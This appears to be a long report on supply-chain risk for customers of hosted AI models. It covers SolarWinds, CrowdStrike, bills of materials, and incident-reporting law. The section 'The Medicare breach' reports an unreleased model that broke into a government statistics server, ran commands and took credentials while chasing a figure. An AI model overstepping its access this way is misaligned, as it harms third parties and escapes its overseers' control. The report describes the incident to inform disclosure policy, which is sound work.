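The attackers used the SUNBURST back door on very few of the customers who had it. SolarWinds warned roughly 33,000 Orion customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version, according to a stock-market filing quoted in *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020). By May 2021, it put the number hacked through SUNBURST at fewer than 100. Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it, and others ran Orion on servers without internet access, where the back door could not contact the attackers.

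*U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reports a slightly higher count from the White House, of at least nine agencies and about 100 companies. The two figures may not conflict, because the same attackers also broke into some organizations without using Orion.

### How FireEye found the back door

FireEye, which sold security software and investigated break-ins for other companies, was also an Orion customer. Its chief executive described the discovery to Congress (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered one.

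More than 100 people then worked on the case almost around the clock. On December 8, FireEye announced that it had been hacked, but it did not yet know how the attackers had got in. Its investigators had exhausted nearly every other lead when they took the Orion software apart and found the malicious code. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published instructions for detecting the back door the next day. By then, the attackers had been in FireEye's network for several months, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*.

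Few customers could have done the same. Mandia said the other victims learned they had been compromised only when law enforcement or a business partner told them. Even FireEye found the back door in Orion only because it already knew that somebody had broken in and went looking, not by inspecting the update when it arrived.

In 2020, before the attack was identified, two customers reported security incidents to SolarWinds that turned out to be part of it, but SolarWinds did not connect them at the time. The customer with the best investigators identified the attack first, even though SolarWinds had reports from several customers to compare.

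### Disconnecting Orion was the easy part

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks, responded on December 13 with *Emergency Directive 21-01*. The directive ordered civilian departments to disconnect or switch off affected versions of Orion immediately and confirm this by noon the next day. Departments with the necessary skills first had to copy the machines' memory, which would be lost when the power went off, and search their stored network traffic for contact with unfamiliar addresses. CISA also published the hash of the malicious file so that anyone with Orion could quickly check for it. It told departments not to install SolarWinds' repaired version until they heard more.

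Disconnecting Orion did not remove an intruder who had already used it to get in. FireEye found that the attackers preferred to move around with stolen passwords and routinely deleted their own tools, including back doors, once they had another way in. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy disabled the SUNBURST back door by activating a "kill switch" they had found in it, but this had no effect on intruders who no longer needed the back door.

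In January 2021, CISA sorted networks into three groups: those that had never run an affected version of SolarWinds Orion, those where the back door had only made its first automatic contact, and those with signs of further activity. A department could claim to be in the middle group only if a forensic investigation supported it. If it couldn't investigate, it had to assume it had been broken into. Departments that had gone back to an older version of Orion were not exempt, because the intruders could have entered before the change. They also had to label and isolate their backups so that nobody would reinstall the back door by accident.

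All this depended on old logs. SolarWinds signed one malicious file on March 24, 2020, 264 days before the directive. CISA later required departments that kept using Orion to store Orion's logs for at least 180 days. A department that had kept only that minimum in 2020 would have had records back to mid-June when the directive came out, and could not have ruled out an intrusion in the spring.

Departments that found signs of further activity had until July 16, 2021, seven months after the discovery, to complete CISA's instructions for removing the intruders. CISA's *Analysis Report AR21-134A Eviction Guidance* (2021) warned that this would mean disconnecting the whole network from the internet for three to five days. Another 60 days of close monitoring followed, according to Alder, who quotes CISA as saying that the attackers had shown "extreme patience". A department that searched thoroughly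 and found nothing still could not be certain that the intruders were gone.

Some departments used outside companies to host Orion, which is the closest parallel in this episode to using a hosted model. CISA told those departments to list every such system and ask each host directly whether it had used an affected version. If a commercial host said yes, the department had to report the incident and describe what data had been exposed. The department had no machine of its own to examine, so its report depended on a complete list of suppliers and an accurate answer from the host.

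### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The attack led to a presidential order in 2021 that promoted software bills of materials, which are lists of a program's components. It also led the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sue SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, on October 30, 2023, for fraud and internal control failures. SEC (2023) alleged that they had overstated the company's security and hidden known weaknesses. Its evidence included a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the company's remote access "not very secure".

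A federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds on July 18, 2024. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024) discusses the ruling and comes from a law firm that had filed a brief supporting SolarWinds' position. The judge found that the company had reported "brutally bad news" within two days of learning it, while the facts were still changing. He also refused to fault it for not linking the two earlier customer incidents, because their importance was clear only in hindsight.

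The one SEC claim that survived concerned a Security Statement that SolarWinds had published on its website to reassure customers. The statement described strict limits on employees' access and firm password rules. The SEC alleged that the company had given out administrator access almost indiscriminately, and that a researcher had found the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", publicly available. SolarWinds argued that the statement was written for customers, not investors, but the judge ruled that false statements on a public website can count as securities fraud.

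No court decided whether the statement was false. The two sides told the court on July 2, 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case and cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) cites only the agency's discretion as the reason.

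Customers gained little from two years of litigation, which was about investors' losses. In the 2024 ruling, the judge dismissed the claims about press releases and podcasts because their praise of the company's security was too vague for anyone to rely on, but let the claim about specific practices go ahead. A customer that wants security promises it can rely on should ask the supplier for specific ones, preferably in the contract.

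### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's customers could choose which version of the sensor program to run, and many stayed one or two versions behind the latest. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), this choice did not apply to content files, which define the suspicious behavior the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike sent these files straight to customers' machines so that it could respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

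On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a content file that crashed Windows. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that was defined with 21 fields, although the sensor supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because every test and every earlier file had accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never needed to read it. The new file required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and the machine crashed.

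CrowdStrike's software for checking content files before release also assumed there would be 21 values, so it passed the file. Nobody had tried the new file in a working sensor. The company relied on a March stress test and on four earlier files of the same type that had worked. It did not release the new file in stages.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then, more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Part of the sensor loads early as Windows starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download a corrected file, and staff had to repair them by hand. It took ten days, until July 29, for about 99% of Windows sensors to come back online.

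Staying a version or two behind gave customers almost no protection. The fault was in sensor version 7.11, released in February, and all later versions, so most customers who were slightly behind probably had it. Customers with older sensors avoided the fault but had gone without nearly five months of improvements. Computers that were switched off for those 78 minutes were unaffected.

CrowdStrike has since added staged rollouts, in which it sends a new content file to a small group of machines, then waits and checks for problems before sending it to a larger group. If the first group had been 1% of the affected machines, the July file would have crashed about 80,000 of them instead of eight million. Customers can now choose when and where content files are installed, and can subscribe to release notes. However, the sensor cannot recognize the newest attacks until the file arrives. A hospital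 might reasonably update its office computers first and its ward computers a few hours later.

### Where the comparison with hosted models holds

The table compares what a customer could do in each case. The CrowdStrike column describes July 2024, before the new controls.

| The customer wants to | SolarWinds Orion | CrowdStrike sensor | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an update | Could keep the old version | Could delay the program, but not content files | Can usually pin the weights, but not the safeguards or serving stack |
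| Examine what changed | Could take the software apart, with rare skills | Could study the file and the crash records | Can only study the answers |
| Cut the supplier off | Had to disconnect servers, then search the network | Had to remove the sensor from each machine | Can stop sending requests |
| Return to an earlier version | Could reinstall one | Had to wait for CrowdStrike to withdraw the file, then repair crashed machines | Depends on the provider, unless the weights are public |

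The main thing customers of a hosted model lose is the ability to inspect what they are using. When customers have their own copies, only one has to find a fault for the rest to be able to check for it. Thousands of organizations had SUNBURST on their servers for months without finding it, but once FireEye did, every other customer could check its own copy against the published hash. In CrowdStrike's case, Microsoft published its own analysis of the crash, so customers did not have to rely on CrowdStrike's account alone. Nobody outside Anthropic could run such a check or analysis for its 2025 serving bugs. The nearest substitute for a published hash would be the provider's list of affected requests, which customers would have to take on trust.

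Having a copy of the model would only partly solve this. A skilled analyst can read Orion's code and work out what each part does, but cannot read a model's weights that way. Customers who run open-weight models are therefore better off than customers of hosted ones, but not as well off as FireEye was.

Cutting off a hosted model is much easier than removing Orion. Orion was connected to everything it monitored, so CISA's first instructions were to treat all those machines as compromised and rebuild them. The insurer's sorting model has no way to reach its network once the insurer stops sending requests. But if the problem were in an agent with access to its servers, or in a gateway library such as LiteLLM, the insurer would have to search its network much as Orion's customers did.

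A provider can also repair a hosted model for everyone at once. SolarWinds had a clean version of Orion ready within three days of learning about the attack, but each customer still had to install it, and some departments were still removing intruders the following summer. CrowdStrike fixed the fault on its side in 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to recover. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours, and its customers did not have to do anything. However, a bad change can reach everyone just as quickly, unless the provider releases it in stages. A central repair can also destroy evidence. CISA had departments copy the memory of their Orion servers before switching them off, but customers of a hosted model can only hope that the provider keeps a record of the faulty system.

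A repair also doesn't correct the answers that customers have already used. If somebody tampered with the insurer's model and nobody noticed for 264 days, the time the malicious Orion file went undetected, 528,000 letters would be in doubt at 2,000 letters a day. Sorting them again with a different provider's model, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, would cost about $1,080 at September prices. If the two models' answers differed on 5% of the letters, staff would have to read 26,400 letters, or about 880 hours of work at two minutes each. The insurer could make this comparison only if it had kept the letters and the original answers.

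The closest parallel is between CrowdStrike's content files and a provider's safeguard layer. Pinning a version doesn't stop either from changing, as customers of Claude Fable 5 found when it returned with a stricter classifier in July 2026. After its outage, CrowdStrike let customers delay content files, and AI customers might reasonably ask for the same control over classifiers.

Model providers have a better reason than CrowdStrike did to refuse to let customers delay updates. A company that delays a CrowdStrike file mainly puts itself at risk. If customers could delay a classifier that blocks a new jailbreak, people who wanted to use the jailbreak would choose the delay, and the harm could fall on anyone. That argument does not apply to including the safeguards' version number in each reply. It is also weaker against giving established customers a few days to run their regression sets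 on a new classifier before it takes effect, at least when the change is routine rather than an urgent fix.

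## Can a bill of materials cover a hosted model?

Departments could follow CISA's order to disconnect Orion only if they knew where it was installed. A program that somebody bought and installed is fairly easy to find, but the many components inside most programs are much harder to find. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists these components in a machine-readable form, and several governments now want to extend SBOMs to AI models.

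### What an SBOM contains

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out 17 fields. Nine describe the list itself, such as who wrote it, when, and with which tool. The other eight describe a component, and the author fills them in again for every component in the program. An entry for Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs, might look like this:

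| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | log4j-core |
| Producer | Apache Software Foundation |
| Version | 2.14.1 |
| Identifier | pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 |
| Hash value | A 64-character code computed from the file |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| License | Apache-2.0 |
| Dependency relationship | Included in the insurer's claims software |

The identifier follows a standard pattern, so software can use it to look up the component in databases of known flaws. Most SBOMs use one of two file formats, CycloneDX or SPDX.

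When somebody announces a flaw in a component, the insurer's software searches its SBOMs for the affected versions and lists the programs that may need repair. If a program's SBOM is complete and doesn't list the component, the insurer can leave that program alone. A program that contains the component may still be safe, for example because it never uses the faulty part. Its supplier can say so in a separate machine-readable notice.

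### Did inventories help with Log4j?

On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company privately reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project. An attacker who got a program to log a specially written line of text could make the program run the attacker's code. Somebody else made the flaw public before Apache had released an upgrade. Programmers had built Log4j into thousands of software packages, and nobody had a list of them.

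The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study major incidents, describes how organizations scrambled to find their own copies of Log4j. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about as much as 16 people work in a year.

The Board consulted nearly 80 organizations and individuals. It found that the organizations with the most effective responses knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act on that knowledge. Israel's national cyber agency, for example, combined vulnerability scans with a database of systems and their settings. But Israeli officials credited their quick repairs to having the right people and resources, so it is hard to say how much the database contributed.

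The Board spoke with groups representing organizations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find Log4j. The Board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of software that could process the lists. The missing version numbers mattered because researchers kept finding more flaws in Log4j and Apache kept releasing upgrades, so a customer had to know which release it had and check again a few days later.

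This was an early test, since the US government had published its first minimum elements only five months before. Those elements covered only top-level dependencies, the components a program uses directly, and Log4j was often buried deeper. The 2026 version covers every layer. CISA now writes that organizations with SBOMs respond significantly faster to new flaws, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements. The Log4j review supports knowing what software one runs, but it doesn't show that an SBOM is the way to find out.

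### US policy since 2021

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, the cybersecurity order that followed the SolarWinds attack, on May 12, 2021. Two months later, a Commerce Department agency published the first minimum elements for a software bill of materials, which had seven data fields. CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced them on July 29, 2026, with a version that adds ten fields, including the hash and the license. The new version creates no legal requirements. It applies to all software, but leaves any extra fields for hosted software and AI to later work.

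Six months earlier, the White House had relaxed its rules for buying software. Federal agencies had needed a signed statement from the producer, on a standard form, before they could use certain software (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Budget director Vought withdrew that requirement on January 23 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling the old processes "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software. They may keep using the form, and their contracts may include a right to request an SBOM.

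A footnote in Vought's memo is more relevant to hosted models. If an agency asks for SBOMs from a cloud platform, the contract should specify the "runtime production environment", meaning the software running when customers use the service. For a hosted model, that would include much of the serving stack. But agencies can decide whether to ask, and a private customer would have to negotiate the same right.

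### How far the EU's law reaches

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include an SBOM in the technical documentation they keep for regulators. They don't have to give it to customers. Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027, although the duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents began on September 11, 2026.

The law probably doesn't cover most hosted models. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, explains that a product is in scope if users download, install or otherwise receive it and run it on their own systems. Software that runs remotely is usually out of scope.

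There is an exception for remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed. For example, if customers install a provider's own coding tool and it can't work without the provider's model, the model service might count as part of the product. The exception probably doesn't apply when another company's app calls the same model through the API. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which is based on the March draft of the guidance, explains that an outside company's online service is treated more like a third-party component, and the app's manufacturer has to assess its risks and exercise due diligence. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* describes the same approach to a third party's storage service under the final version.

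The guidance isn't binding, and the Commission may still publish more on how the Act fits with the EU AI Act, which has its own documentation rules for providers. For now, a company that sells an app built on someone else's model must assess a component whose contents it can't list.

### Fields for models and datasets

An AI-BOM extends the list to models, datasets and their origins. Both main file formats can now record these. CycloneDX treats a model as a component of the type "machine-learning-model" and attaches a model card with fields for the model's task, architecture, inputs and outputs, test results, intended users and limitations. GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, one developer's first attempt to fit German government proposals into CycloneDX, puts the training methods in the card and lists each training dataset as a separate component.

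The AI profile of SPDX 3 has similar fields for the model's type, training, settings, limitations and test metrics. It also has fields for energy use, safety risk and how autonomously the system acts. A separate dataset profile records how the data was collected, any known bias, and whether it includes sensitive personal information.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published its own list in May. The list has 50 optional elements in seven groups and is meant to supplement an ordinary SBOM. The table shows who could fill in the elements for a product built on a closed hosted model.

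| Group (number of elements) | The customer can fill in | Only the provider can fill in |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself (10) | Everything | Nothing |
| Whole system (9) | Name, version, components, purpose, and data flow as far as the provider | What happens to the data inside the provider's systems |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, date, producer, description, inputs and outputs, license, links to documents | Hash, hash algorithm, size and architecture, training methods |
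| Datasets (10) | Its own data, such as documents the model searches | Almost everything about the training data |
| Infrastructure (2) | Its own servers and gateway | Serving software and chips |
| Security (4) | Its own controls; links to the provider's certificates and security notices | The controls around the model, unless it publishes them |
| Performance (2) | Uptime, speed and its own test results | Internal security tests |

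The customer can fill in nine of the 13 model elements, but mostly by copying what the provider has published. If the provider replaced the weights without saying so, all nine could stay the same. The hash would change, but the customer can't compute it without the model files.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, criticize the G7 list. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so the objection is to this list rather than to the idea of one. They argue that "minimum elements" can't serve as a minimum if nobody has to include them, and that elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two companies would fill them in differently. As a starting point for discussion, they suggest 21 fields covering the names, versions, suppliers, hashes, licenses and origins of models and datasets. They would also require an ordinary SBOM for the software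 around the model, which would include a gateway library such as LiteLLM.

### An entry for the insurer's letter sorter

Suppose the insurer reaches GPT-6 Luna through a gateway library on its own server and keeps Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a fallback. Its entry might look like this, with invented version numbers, terms and test results:

| Item | Entry | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
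| Product | Letter sorter 3.4, owned by the claims department | Own records |
| Gateway | Open-source library, version 4.2.1, with its hash; holds keys for OpenAI and Anthropic | Installed files |
| Main model | GPT-6 Luna, with the exact name used in requests; believed to be a snapshot | OpenAI's documentation, checked December 1 |
| Weights | Hash and precision unknown | Asked December 1, no answer |
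| Seller and host | Bought directly from OpenAI; data center unknown | Contract |
| Region | United States | Contract; the insurer can't check it |
| Instructions and settings | System prompt 12, with its hash; reasoning off | Own records |
| Safeguard behavior | Refuses 2 of 40 borderline letters; staff sort these by hand; classifier version unknown | Own test, December 1 |
| Normal results | 965 of 1,000 test letters correct | Regression set, December 1 |
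| Fallback model | Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, with the exact name; 961 of 1,000 correct; handles 1% of letters daily | Own test, December 1 |
| Data sent | Letters without birth dates or bank details; provider keeps them for 30 days | Own filter; contract |

The last column matters because the insurer has checked some entries and is taking the provider's word for others. CISA also wants authors to say whether missing information is unknown to them or being withheld. OpenAI presumably knows its classifier's version, but the insurer wrote this list, so the correct entry is "unknown". Recording when the insurer asked for the version at least shows that it didn't overlook the gap.

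The G7 list has no separate element for the region or the fallback model. The insurer can record both in CycloneDX's free-form properties or in a spreadsheet. Other companies' software won't interpret those entries automatically, which matters little if the insurer is the only reader.

The entry is most useful when the insurer has dozens like it. A customer that learned of the Fireworks breach could search for the host's name and find every product that sent data there. When Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5, the same kind of search would have found every tool that could call it. The entry is less reliable for a model inside another vendor's product, because its accuracy depends on the vendor's answer.

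### Stale lists, few readers and trade secrets

A hosted service may change so often that its software bill of materials (SBOM) is out of date when it arrives. CISA acknowledges that sending a new SBOM after each change could overwhelm both provider and customer, and suggests that customers could fetch the current one through an API. That helps with an announced flaw, since a customer could find most copies of something like Log4j even with last month's SBOM. It helps less with a fault that the provider has already repaired, because the current SBOM describes the repaired system. A customer that negotiates for SBOMs should therefore also ask for dated past versions. In its own records, the customer can update the model name from its logs and the test results from its weekly run, but somebody has to reread the contract.

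Critics also complain that buyers don't use the lists. The Log4j review supports this complaint, and Friedman and Leiserson have only indirect evidence against it. They count more than 24 SBOM tools whose makers signed up for a CISA event in 2024, and 88 related standards and regulations by June 2026. These counts show that companies sell tools and officials write rules, but not that anyone found a flaw faster. Friedman and Leiserson accept that the data alone does little for a customer's security.

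The better argument for a bill of materials is that it can help a customer that never reads it. A contract can oblige the supplier to keep an inventory and answer questions about it, such as whether a newly discovered flaw affects the service. If the supplier has provided a list and the product differs from it, that may itself be a breach of contract. For a small customer without a security team, these contractual rights are probably worth more than the list. But if the supplier doesn't share the inventory, the customer has to trust the supplier's answers.

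Trade secrecy is the hardest objection to overcome. Many of the largest providers treat their training data and the ancestry of their models as secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and mark the gaps as known unknowns, hoping that pressure from buyers will gradually fill them. Customers can also ask for narrower assurances that don't reveal the sources. A European company, for example, could ask for a certificate that the training data came from places with data protection laws. This approach is reasonable for choosing a supplier, but a field marked as unknown doesn't help during an incident.

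### What an AI-BOM would have shown in August 2025

Friedman and Leiserson concede that an AI-BOM can't fully capture how a system behaves at a particular moment. Anthropic's three serving bugs show how much this limit would matter even if Anthropic had given its customers a complete and current list.

The hashes of the weights would have matched, because nobody had changed them. The routing error sent requests to the wrong group of servers, but every server and program on the list would have been genuine. The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration. An SBOM may include configuration files that matter for security, so a changed hash might have shown that somebody had edited one, but not that the edit put stray characters into answers.

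The compiler bug is the closest parallel to Log4j. A complete bill of materials would have named the compiler and its version, and if somebody had already announced the bug, Anthropic could have looked up every server that used it. But the bug was still hidden, so a search for known flaws would have missed it.

The customer's own entries would have become useful once Anthropic named the affected models and dates. A company with 30 products could have looked up which ones used Sonnet 4 or Haiku 3.5, instead of asking 30 teams, and rechecked those products' work from those weeks. To narrow the search to particular answers, it would have needed its request logs, and even those might not show which requests had gone to a faulty server.

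An inventory would have helped more with Claude Code in the spring of 2026, because part of that product runs on the customer's computers. A dated record of installed versions could have shown which programmers had the release that discarded the model's reasoning. But customers would still have had to wait until April 23 for Anthropic to explain that the release was faulty.

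## What must a provider tell its customers, and how soon?

Anthropic fixed the bug that discarded Claude Code's reasoning on April 10, 2026, and explained it to customers on April 23. No law set a deadline for that explanation. Several laws require AI companies to report incidents within days or hours, but nearly all of those reports go to regulators. Customers have a firm legal right to be told about breaches of personal data, but for most other problems they depend on their contract.

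### Reports to regulators

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 (reproduced on the legal website activeMind.legal) requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises large models for the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

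The Act doesn't give a number of days for this. The EU's *Code of Practice* (Oliver, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance, does. A provider that has signed it owes a first report within:

- 2 days, if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
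- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights

The time limit for the first report starts when the provider becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The report can have gaps as long as the provider records them. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The *Code of Practice* also includes a commitment to make it easy for customers and users to report incidents to the provider, but no commitment to warn customers about an incident.

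California's law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the incidents that qualify, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

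California's list also includes theft or alteration of a model's weights, but only if it causes death or injury. An attacker who altered the insurer's sorting model so that it hid letters from one law firm would therefore not trigger a report. Customers couldn't read the report anyway. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state will publish a summary of the incidents reported to it.

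New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, partly by using revenue instead of computing power to define the large developers it covers. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is still much shorter, at 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The report can be brief. The insurance publisher IRMI says it includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so a customer can't sue under it over a late or missing report.

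### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long a provider may wait when it has no deadline. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), OpenAI was training an unreleased model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, and the model had trouble finding the figure. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model then broke into a statistics service belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance system, Medicare. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no patient records.

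OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10, which was 84 days after the breach. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they read it about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI's models had also accessed three other Australian agencies' sites. OpenAI told one of these agencies on September 10, another on September 18 and the last on September 24, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

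OpenAI said it waited so that it could finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The notice was still inaccurate. In the September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by September 28, when it apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), it had acknowledged that the model had retrieved some. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, as saying that Anthropic would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner".

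The *Code of Practice*'s five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches would have run out on August 17 if it had applied, and New York's 72-hour limit on August 15. But both rules require reporting to a regulator, who would still have had to pass the report on to the agency with the vulnerable server. California's law probably wouldn't have covered the breach, since nobody was hurt.

The government caused some of the delay itself. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but it also found that the government's procedures weren't designed for an incident like this. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. A parliamentary committee wanted to go further and place independent experts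 inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the government said it would adopt mandatory safeguards (CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026)), and Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

Services Australia was a bystander here and had no contract naming a contact person. Paying customers can also miss a notice, for example if the provider sends it to whoever opened the account and that person has since left.

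### What the provider owes its customers directly

In the EU, a provider also has to document its model for the companies that build on it, which the AI Act calls "downstream providers". A European insurer that puts its own letter sorter into service would probably count as one. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must "draw up, keep up-to-date and make available" documentation that gives these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. An amendment to the Act came out on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), but the Commission marks no changes to Article 53.

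The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. They include:

- the tasks the model is intended for, its license and the acceptable use policies
- its release date, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the versions of relevant software, and the tools a customer needs to integrate the model
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected it

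The *Code of Practice* commits signatories to update this documentation when they release a new version of the same model, and to keep earlier editions of it for ten years. They also commit to answer a customer's further questions within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the customer needs the answer to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Providers can still protect their trade secrets.

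A company that rents a small open-weight model from an inference host may not be owed any documentation by anyone. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source license from the documentation duty unless they carry systemic risk, and a host that runs someone else's model unmodified is probably not that model's provider under the Act.

Since July 31, 2026, a downstream provider that thinks a model provider has broken these rules can send a complaint form to the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complaints should give reasons and, if possible, evidence, and the Commission doesn't accept anonymous ones. Complainants get a reference number and confidential treatment, but no date for a decision. The channel may help against a provider that keeps refusing to hand over documents,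 but it is too slow to help during an incident.

The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, gives customers a more useful right. For policyholders' letters, the insurer is the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and the model provider is normally its processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 33 requires a processor to tell the controller about any personal data breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. The processor must report even a breach it thinks is harmless, since judging the risk is the controller's job. Article 33 doesn't give processors a deadline in hours, so customers often write one into the contract. A provider's own suppliers owe it the same kind of notice, and each company in the chain can add a few days' delay.

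Two other European rules can require companies to notify customers directly. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that covers cloud services among others, requires companies to warn the recipients of their services, where appropriate, about significant incidents likely to affect those services. In Britain, a supplier designated by the Treasury as a critical third party must send incident reports to the affected financial firms as well as to regulators. Amazon's cloud unit is one of these suppliers. If an incident is serious enough and affects a service that the rules cover, a British bank that uses Claude through Amazon may be owed a report when a bank that buys directly from Anthropic is not.

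### Reports the customer has to make itself

Many of the best-known deadlines fall on the customer, even when the provider is at fault. Under the GDPR, the insurer has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to policyholders is high, the insurer must also tell them without undue delay. European regulators generally treat a controller as aware once its processor has told it, so a provider's delay doesn't use up the insurer's 72 hours, but it does delay any warning to policyholders. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the risk is high.

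Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A firm must send its regulator a first notice of a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one within a month after that. The firm can hardly explain an incident inside a third-party model on that schedule without the provider's help. DORA therefore requires firms' contracts with technology suppliers to include assistance during incidents, at no extra cost or at a price fixed beforehand.

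For services that support critical or important functions, DORA also requires the contract to include measurable service levels and rights to audit the supplier. The supplier must tell the firm about developments that might materially affect its ability to meet those service levels. The firm needs an exit plan, and the supplier must keep the service running for an agreed transition period while the firm moves elsewhere. A hosted model almost certainly counts as a technology service under DORA. The insurer has to assess whether sorting letters is a critical or important function, and it might reasonably decide that it isn't.

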